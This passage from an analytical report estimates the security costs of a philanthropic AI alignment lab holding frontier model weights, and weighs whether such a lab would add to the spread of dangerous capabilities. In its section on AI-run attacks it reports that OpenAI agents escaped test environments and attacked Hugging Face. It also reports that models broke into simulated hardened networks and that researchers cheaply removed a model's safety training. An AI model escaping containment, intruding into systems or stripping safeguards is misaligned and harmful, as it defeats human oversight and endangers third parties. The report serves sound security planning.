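| **Total** | **15.2** | **65.7** | **55.7** | **109.5** | **62.3** | **126.1** | Derived |
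| **Share of the lab's ordinary costs** | **14%** | **6%** | **52%** | **10%** | **58%** | **11%** | Derived |

The shielding row uses MIRI's parts bill. The large site has 125 groups of eight racks, so the parts would cost between $4.4 million and $19 million. The table uses the higher figure, spread over four years. The full 100-decibel enclosures in the draft SL5 standard would probably cost more.

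The lab would need some of the money before it opened. At SL5, rooms, alarms, barriers and shielding would cost about $14 million for the small site and $76 million for the large one (derived).

The size of the security team affects the total more than any price in the table. RAND gives a figure of about 100 people for SL4, and the budget also uses it for SL5 for lack of a better one, which probably understates the cost of SL5. If SL5 needed 150 people, the small site's total would rise from $62.3 million to $87.3 million. But RAND had in mind companies with thousands of staff and many products. A lab with one building, eight racks and no customers might manage SL5 with 40 people, for a total of $32.3 million. These totals are all derived from assumed team sizes. Paying each person $300,000 instead of $500,000 would reduce the cost of a 100-person team by $20 million.

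The table leaves out several costs. A security team of 100 would include people who could steal the weights, and giving all of them the strictest vetting every six months would cost $2 million a year. If the lab had to pay for the custom engineering of a design like RAND's, the $60 million estimated earlier would add $15 million a year over four years (both derived). Waiting time is also omitted, and could cost the large site more than everything in the table.

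Area Development reports that accrediting a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months and that new government rules could double this to 24 to 36 months. A year's delay after the chips had arrived would cost the large site $1 billion in depreciation, or 20 times the price of its secure rooms (derived). A private lab may avoid the wait for official accreditation, because the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues lets a lab's own security chief accredit the building. It would still compete with defence contractors for builders, vault doors and consultants. Some firms rent out finished SCIFs, but these are scarce and tend to be expensive.

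### Why a small lab pays most

The large site has 125 times as many racks as the small one, but at SL5 its security costs only twice as much. The two totals fit a simple formula, in which n is the number of racks:

Yearly cost of SL5 = $61.8 million + $64,000 × n

The first part is the fixed cost, which the lab pays however few racks it has. It makes up 99 per cent of the small site's security bill and 49 per cent of the large one's. Security costs $7.8 million a year per rack at the small site, nearly twice the rack's purchase price, and $126,000 at the large site. A site with 100 racks would pay about $68 million a year for security, equal to 34 per cent of its ordinary costs (all derived).

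| Mostly fixed | Grows with staff | Grows with the site |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Vetting | Monitoring AI agents |
| Attack tests | Staff monitoring | Shielding parts |
| Design and testing of the shielding | Desks in secure rooms | Floor space for racks |
| First few guard posts | | Further guard posts |

The security team is a fixed cost because its workload depends on the attacker and on how many kinds of system the lab runs. Secure rooms have fixed costs too. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a contractor, points out that a SCIF of any size needs a soundproofed door, an alarm system, a design and a project manager, so a 900-square-foot room costs more than half as much as an 1,800-square-foot one.

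Estimates of security as a percentage of a data centre's cost can therefore mislead a small lab. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that equipment to monitor the traffic entering and leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the site's cost. That is up to $400,000 at the large site. At the small one it is up to $3,200, which would pay one engineer for less than two days (derived).

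*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies security rules in seven American industries. It warns that overly strict requirements could shut out small AI firms, and recommends matching rules to an organisation's risk and capacity. These criteria can conflict for a small lab with a borrowed frontier model, because the lab has little capacity but its copy is as dangerous as the lender's.

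A small lab could better cut its fixed costs by sharing a security team with other nonprofits or asking the lender to run the monitoring. Mitch and colleagues also suggest giving AI developers more access to government attack tests and staff vetting. Free attack tests would save the small site up to $4.8 million a year at SL5, or 8 per cent of the bill (derived).

### The cost of slower research

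Security also slows research, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how much, so the table shows three assumed slowdowns. Lost research is valued at what the lab pays to produce it. A 5 per cent slowdown at the large site therefore costs 5 per cent of $1.1 billion, or $55 million.

| Slowdown (assumed) | Small site: lost work | Small site: SL5 total | Large site: lost work | Large site: SL5 total |
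|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $5.4 million | $67.7 million | $55 million | $181 million |
| 20 per cent | $21.6 million | $83.9 million | $220 million | $346 million |
| 50 per cent | $54 million | $116.3 million | $550 million | $676 million |

The totals add the cost of lost work to the direct costs in the budget, and all the dollar figures are derived. Raising the slowdown from 5 to 50 per cent multiplies the large site's total by 3.7 and the small site's by 1.7. The lost work costs more than all the guards, engineers and shielding together once the slowdown passes about 11 per cent at the large site, or 58 per cent at the small one.

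The two sites should therefore have different priorities. At the large site, recovering one percentage point of lost research is worth $11 million a year, enough to pay 22 engineers to build faster approval systems and better enclave tools. At the small site, a point is worth about $1.1 million, or two engineers (derived). The small site would save more by finding a way to manage with a smaller security team.

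These sums may be too pessimistic because they include a slowdown in the chips as well as the people, and researchers waiting for an approval can leave a long job running. If the chips stayed fully busy on useful work, a 20 per cent slowdown in staff work would cost $20 million in pay at either site, rather than $220 million at the large one. If the lab also kept most projects outside the enclave, so that the slowdown affected only the 50 researchers with access, the loss would be $5 million (both derived).

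But pay and depreciation may understate the loss. A finding that comes after a company has released its next model is worth less, even if it cost the same to produce.

Responding to alarms has a similar cost. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Shutting down the chips for a day would cost the large site $2.7 million in depreciation and the small one $22,000. One false alarm a month would therefore cost $33 million a year at the large site and about $260,000 at the small one (all figures derived). The small site can afford to let anyone on duty switch everything off. Staff at the large one would be tempted to wait for proof, and a thief could use the delay.

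### How nuclear power compares

Nuclear plants are a useful comparison because their owners also guard against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. American plants must prepare for cyberattacks and for trained attackers who are willing to die, carry explosives and automatic weapons, and have help from an insider.

Security made up 4.3 per cent of the nuclear plants' total generating cost, according to Perkins. The large site would spend 6 per cent at SL3 and 11 per cent at SL5. Most of the difference comes from monitoring AI agents, which a nuclear plant doesn't have to do. Without that monitoring, the large site would spend 1.4 per cent at SL3, 5.4 per cent at SL4 and 6.9 per cent at SL5 (derived). The large site's budget therefore looks plausible for an industry with serious security rules.

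If the small site spent 4.3 per cent of its ordinary costs on security, it would have $4.6 million, enough for nine security engineers and no guards. SL3 costs more than three times that. An average nuclear plant's operating budget for security was about $14 million a year, or $18 million after the same assumed inflation. A nonprofit with eight racks would spend nearly as much at SL3, and more than three times as much at SL5 (all derived).

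The plants also spend their security budgets differently from the lab. Guards and other security staff took 70 per cent of the average plant's security budget, and training took 19 per cent. The plants' cybersecurity programmes cost about $1.3 million a year each, less than the reference lab spends on three engineers. Nuclear fuel is heavy, radioactive and impossible to copy, so a plant can concentrate on keeping people out. A lab has to stop people from copying a file that its own staff use all day, and that work depends more on engineers than on guards.

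The industry's history suggests that a lab should expect bills it didn't plan for. Adjusted for inflation, security spending across all American plants rose from $831 million in 2006 to $1.74 billion in 2010, then settled at about $1.15 billion by 2017. Most of the increase was capital spending, which rose from $63 million to $787 million. A lab that builds to version 0.1 of the SL5 draft could face a similar increase when the final standard appears.

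The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, proposes looser rules on security, drug testing and fatigue. The commission expects net savings of $45 million to $52 million a year for the industry and the regulator. That is about 4 per cent of what the plants spent on security in 2017 (derived), so even a government set on cutting regulation expects nuclear security to remain expensive. One idea in the proposal is to specify the result that a security system must achieve and let the operator choose the cheapest way to achieve it, which could also help a lab.

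### How AI safety grants compare

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving awarded $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave out about $140 million in a year. The table compares one year of direct security costs with both amounts.

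| One year of security | Share of the Redwood grant (derived) | Share of the $140 million (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| SL3, small site | 42% | 11% |
| SL4, small site | 152% | 40% |
| SL5, small site | 170% | 45% |
| SL3, large site | 180% | 47% |
| SL4, large site | 299% | 78% |
| SL5, large site | 345% | 90% |

A major donor could afford SL3 at the small site, though it would cost as much as 30 researchers. Protecting the site's eight racks at SL5 would take nearly half of what Coefficient's technical team gives to the whole field. Resolution's $160 million could fund the reference lab at the small site for almost 18 months with no extra security, just under 16 months at SL3, and 11 months at SL5 (derived).

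The large site needs a much larger donor, because its ordinary costs of $1.1 billion are about eight times what Coefficient's technical team gives in a year. A donor who could pay that much could probably pay another 11 per cent for security. Such donors may exist. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, though half of that is for global health charities and the increase is a one-off. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

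TNW points out that this money depends on the value of AI companies. If their shares fall, donations will probably fall too, and AI shares did fall sharply this autumn. A research lab can get through a bad year by hiring fewer people, but it can't safely halve its guards and night staff while it still has the weights, and almost all of the small site's security bill is fixed.

A lab should therefore keep at least a year's security costs in reserve, or decide in advance when it will give up the weights. Giving them up is easier with a borrowed model, because the lab can delete its copy and stop most of the spending within months while the lender keeps the original. A nonprofit that had trained its own model would lose its main asset if it deleted the only copies.

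### What money cannot buy at SL5

A lab can buy most of what SL3 requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's ASL-3 standard, which is somewhat weaker than SL3, as having proved feasible overall. The SL5 columns in the budget show only what it would cost to attempt SL5, because several things the draft standard requires aren't available at any price.

Chips with all the required protections weren't on sale in March 2026. A lab could partly make up for this with the large, pre-checked blocks of code that Thiergart and colleagues suggest. These need no help from the chip maker, so the lab could get some protection by spending more on engineers, but the extra complexity would slow research further.

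Reliable screening of incoming data doesn't exist either. The draft requires labs to pay for research on it, but even if a donor doubled the budget, the research might not produce a method that works.

The rest depends on governments, which control the strongest encryption devices, official vetting and the teams that could test a lab's defences with a state's most advanced attacks.

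## Whether a philanthropic lab would add to proliferation

Even a well-protected lab gives thieves another possible source of frontier weights, so a donor has to consider whether the lab would add to proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who don't already have them. That depends on how likely a theft is, how much better the stolen model would be than those the thief could get anyway, and what the lab spreads in other ways, such as through its papers and former staff.

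### How one more lab changes the odds

Suppose five companies hold frontier models, each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in any year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that none is robbed in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. The table shows how adding a nonprofit lab changes that figure. The chances for individual labs are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones.

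| Yearly chance of theft at each lab (invented) | Chance of at least one theft in a year (derived) |
|---|---|
| Five companies at 10 per cent | 41 per cent |
| The same five, plus a nonprofit at 10 per cent | 47 per cent |
| The same five, plus a nonprofit at 30 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Five companies at 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| The same five, plus a nonprofit at 30 per cent | 37 per cent |

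A poorly secured nonprofit lab adds more to the overall risk of theft when the other labs are well secured. If the nonprofit has a 30 per cent chance of theft, it adds 18 percentage points to the overall risk when the companies are at 10 per cent each, and 27 points when they are at 2 per cent. A nonprofit that stayed at SL3 while the companies moved to SL5 would therefore add more to the risk each year.

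The assumption of independence is wrong in at least two ways. First, thieves choose their targets, and a state that could mount only one operation a year would pick the weakest lab. If an attack on any of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of success, adding a nonprofit would raise the state's chance only if the nonprofit were less secure. A nonprofit with a 30 per cent chance of being breached would triple it. Second, labs share software and suppliers, so one flaw could expose several at once. If the same flaw exposed all five companies, the chance of at least one theft would be 10 per cent instead of 41, and a sixth lab would raise that chance only if it were weaker than the rest.

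### Training a model or holding a copy

The calculations above count thefts of any model from any lab. A borrowed model needs a different calculation because it can be stolen from either the lender or the nonprofit. If the lender has a 10 per cent chance of losing it and the nonprofit has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that a thief gets it from at least one of them is 37 per cent. If the nonprofit's chance is also 10 per cent, the combined chance falls to 19 per cent. The inputs to both calculations are invented.

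| | Lab trains its own model | Lab holds a company's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab adds | A new model | Another copy of an existing one |
| Likely quality | Behind the frontier, unless donors spend billions | Same as the lender's |
| Yearly chance that a thief gets the model, with the nonprofit at 30 per cent | Rises from zero to 30 per cent | Rises from 10 to 37 per cent |
| Other secrets a thief could take | The lab's training methods and data | Parts of the lender's design |
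| Way out if security falls behind | Delete the lab's main asset | Delete the copy |

A model that the nonprofit trains itself would probably add less risk than a borrowed one, as long as it is no better than models anyone can download, since stealing it would then be pointless. But if donors paid for a true frontier model, the nonprofit would in effect be a sixth frontier company. A nonprofit that borrows a model has something worth stealing from the first day. The riskiest arrangement would be borrowing a model that the lender keeps secret, because a thief could not pay for access to its abilities and so would have more reason to steal it.

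### The record of leaks and thefts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If five companies had guarded frontier weights for three years by then (assumed), the chance of no thefts would be 21 per cent if each company had a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft, and under 1 per cent if each had a 30 per cent chance (derived). The record therefore counts against very high rates, unless spies have taken weights without anyone noticing or announcing it, which is quite possible because most top-tier state operations never become public.

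Weights have also leaked without a break-in. Meta's LLaMA did, and a Mistral model reportedly leaked through a firm that held a copy. A nonprofit that borrowed another lab's weights would be in the same position as that firm.

The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then was an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts and, in a limited number of them, accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the intruders accessed unfinished model weights but mainly wanted access tokens so they could resell use of AI models.

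A second break-in followed on 24 October. The intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own program there, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). The damage also spread to customers. Attackers used a stolen Fireworks key to enter internal systems at Cursor, which makes coding software, and released a malicious version of the Claude Code extension through Cursor's marketplace, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

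Fireworks has not said that anyone took a finished frontier model, and access to weights doesn't prove that the intruders copied them. But investors had valued the company at $17.5 billion in July, and the group behind the first break-in was after money, so this looks like the kind of attacker that SL3 should stop. A nonprofit that rented its research machines from a small cloud provider would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and its lender, like Cursor, could be harmed by a weakness in another organization's security.

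### Attacks that AI carries out

RAND set the attacker budgets in its analysis in 2024, when a serious attack needed a team of skilled people. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

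An amateur with RAND's maximum of $1,000 could pay for about six such runs, and a crime syndicate with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 (derived). Models are also improving quickly. Earlier in 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished an easier 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the previous version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

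A real theft would cost more than $168. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the slightly older model, found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evading detection remains the weak point, it is still worth paying staff to watch for intruders.

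Cheap attacks also move the chance of at least one successful theft back towards the 59 per cent in the table. A state that needs 100 specialists for a year has to choose one target, but a thief who pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can try every lab. Several labs could also be breached in one week, because the same AI system would look for the same flaws everywhere. An air gap and a hardware cap on outgoing data would hold up better than most defences, since neither depends on software having no flaws.

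One theft could make others easier, because a stolen model without its safeguards would be very useful for stealing from other labs. A nonprofit might itself remove a model's safeguards for research, and would then have to store that version.

The lab could also attack someone by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives Hugging Face's own account, in which an AI system carried out the entire attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from their test environments. OpenAI has far more security staff than the reference lab would have. An alignment lab that tests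 dangerous behaviour in agents would run the same kind of risk, and securing the weights would not prevent it.

Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with AI, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes investigating it with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on the company's own machines so that the attackers' data and the credentials stayed there. A nonprofit could do the same at little cost. But open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by more than half a year, so the nonprofit's defensive tools would be older than a well-equipped attacker's unless the lender let it use the borrowed model for defense.

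### What a thief would gain over models already available

Stealing a model spreads its abilities only if the thief couldn't have got them another way. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. Someone who wants a model without safeguards also doesn't need to steal one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in removing safeguards, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200.

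A stolen model can still be more dangerous than a published one. A developer that plans to publish weights can first test the model and weaken its most dangerous skills, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Bengio and colleagues note that a stolen model carries the risks of an open-weight model, but without these precautions.

The next table estimates the head start a thief would get from a lab with a 30 per cent yearly chance of theft. The estimates assume that the chance is spread evenly over time, and that somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model when the lead runs out. The last column averages over all cases, including those without a theft.

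| Lead over open-weight models when the lab gets the model (assumed) | Chance of theft before the lead runs out (derived) | Average head start for the thief (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 per cent | 4 days |
| 6 months | 16 per cent | 15 days |
| 12 months | 30 per cent | 58 days |

Doubling the lead roughly quadruples the average head start, because the thief has more time to steal the model and gains more from stealing it. At a lab with a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft, the head starts would be about a third as long. The nonprofit's choice of model therefore matters as much as its security. A year-old model that open-weight releases have already matched would give the thief no head start.

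This calculation applies to dangers that depend on being ahead of others, such as hacking, where defenders can patch their systems once they have equally good tools. It is less suited to biological weapons. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model has designed. If an old closed model could help make such agents and no open-weight model could, losing its weights would still be serious.

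Pilz and colleagues also explain why abilities spread without theft. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The same improvements help the biggest spenders, who usually stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences. Theft breaks this pattern because the thief gets the leader's model at once.

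Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years. If both trends continued, the cost of matching 2026's leading training run, projected at $1.1 billion, would fall to $10 million, RAND's limit for a routine state operation, in about three and a half years (derived). Open-weight releases come much sooner than that, and the timing of the next good one is what matters to most would-be users.

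### Copying a model through its answers

A rival company can also get part of a model's ability by distillation, without access to the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges (sourced) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
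| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost about $480,000 (derived). That is less than half the budget RAND assumes for one operation by a crime syndicate, and buying access carries less risk of prison than such an operation.

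Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls it already favoured. It also says that labs commonly and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Fortune (2026) asks where standard industry practice begins. China's embassy in Washington had already denied similar accusations, TechRadar reports. The US government, however, takes Anthropic's side. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about such campaigns. The agencies name six Chinese companies and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop.

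Distillation may be less useful than it seems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation also requires the developer to keep selling access. Someone who has the weights has the whole model permanently, including skills that the developer blocks for customers.

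Even so, these campaigns make a nonprofit's borrowed copy look less important. If the lender sells public access to the same model, a foreign company can use that access to distil much of what it wants, then publish the result. The nonprofit has no customers, so outsiders couldn't distil the model through it unless they first broke into its network.

### Whether a short lead makes theft less worthwhile

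In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI systems automate AI research. Its *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the scenario's assumptions about theft, based partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. Dean counts a lab as meeting a security level if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the matching attacker from stealing the weights in under two months.

In the scenario, the leading American company reaches SL3 in 2026, mainly by restricting fast internet connections out of its data centres. China steals its best model anyway in early 2027. The company then moves to SL4, and with top-priority help from the government it gets from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. The recent security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so they look close to the first part of this timetable so far. The professionals Dean polled largely agreed that a state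 would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

China steals only one model in the scenario. The company's new defences make the next theft slower and more expensive, and by then China is only two or three months behind, so it has less to gain. If copying the file takes three months and the victim's lead is also three months, others will have matched the model by the time the thief has it.

This argument applies to a nonprofit with a copy of a model already on sale, but it has limits. A state that had placed a spy or hidden software in the lab years earlier could act within days of the weights arriving. Three months could also mean a much larger gap once AI speeds up AI research because, as Dean notes, such a lead can compound. A state might then spend heavily to get a model that was only weeks ahead.

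Dean's figures on spies are more encouraging for a small lab. Dean assumes that 0.5 to 1 per cent of employees with privileged access are leaking to the other side, a rate based roughly on spies in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, the reference lab, with 50 people in its enclave, would have a 22 to 39 per cent chance of including at least one spy, and a company with 1,000 such employees would have a chance of over 99 per cent (both derived). A foreign service might try harder to recruit from a short list of 50, but the lab would also have far fewer people to check.

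### Methods and people

A lab can lose its research ideas as well as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research ideas, six more than RAND lists for stealing weights. The experts they consulted thought that human spying and weak internal procedures gave every class of attacker, including amateurs, a good chance of success.

Dean makes the same point with file sizes, comparing two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of a month's most useful secrets. The weights are two billion times larger, although Dean gives the ratio as about a million. No cap on outgoing data could stop a kilobyte from getting out. Dean thinks an attacker in 2025 might have got such secrets by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

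In early 2023 an intruder stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where its staff discussed their work, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but not the public.

An alignment lab would deliberately publish most of its ideas. Publishing a better way to detect lying in a model helps everyone who wants honest models, including foreign companies, and few people would call that proliferation. Publishing a way to train models more cheaply is different, because at the past rate of algorithmic progress, a trick that cut training costs by a third would give anyone who copied it the equivalent of nearly five months of progress (derived). A lab that trained its own frontier model would find such tricks even without looking for them. One that only studied finished models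 on loan would find fewer, though the weights can reveal some of the lender's methods.

The nonprofit could protect its weights and its ideas separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that guards its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, where level 2 requires little more than good industry practice. Their top two levels could restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would defeat the purpose of a lab that exists to share its results. As a compromise, the nonprofit could publish safety methods by default and review anything that makes training cheaper or safeguards easier to remove.

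Staff who leave also take methods with them. If 15 per cent of the 200 staff left each year (assumed), 30 people a year would take their experience to other employers (derived). Some would probably join AI companies and help them build stronger models. This drawback is real but hard to separate from a benefit, because the same people would take safety skills to places that need them. Far more people, with much more knowledge of how to train frontier models, already move between companies.

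### Weighing the two sides

The strongest evidence that a new lab would add to proliferation comes from Fireworks and the Mistral leak, where models or data leaked through a company holding them for someone else. A nonprofit would have less money for security and less experience than its lender, and it would have a culture of sharing. The cost of attacks is also falling faster than a small lab can harden its systems.

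However, a nonprofit without customers could adopt an air gap and a very low cap on outgoing data, which could make it safer than the lender.

The lab might even reduce the total risk if companies adopted security methods it had developed. In the first model, adding a sixth lab with a 10 per cent risk of theft would leave the overall chance of theft at 41 per cent if the lab's work cut each company's risk from 10 to about 8 per cent. A lab with a 30 per cent risk would have to cut each company's risk to about 3 per cent to offset the risk it added (both derived). The smaller improvement seems achievable for a lab that tested air-gapped research tools and published what worked. The larger improvement seems out of reach, and a lab with such poor security would have little credibility as a source of advice.

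The lab could do most of its security research without holding frontier weights. It could build an isolated site, load an open-weight model and pay people to try to steal it. If they succeeded, the lab would be embarrassed but otherwise unharmed. The benefit to security is therefore a good reason to fund the research, but it only weakly supports lending the lab a secret model.

Holding only older models has a similar drawback. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, a leak of the closed one usually does little harm, but by then most researchers could download the open-weight model instead. The exceptions are projects that need that particular model, for instance to find out why it misbehaved in a known incident. An old copy would suit that work well, provided its owner had first checked it for abilities, especially in biology, that no published model has.
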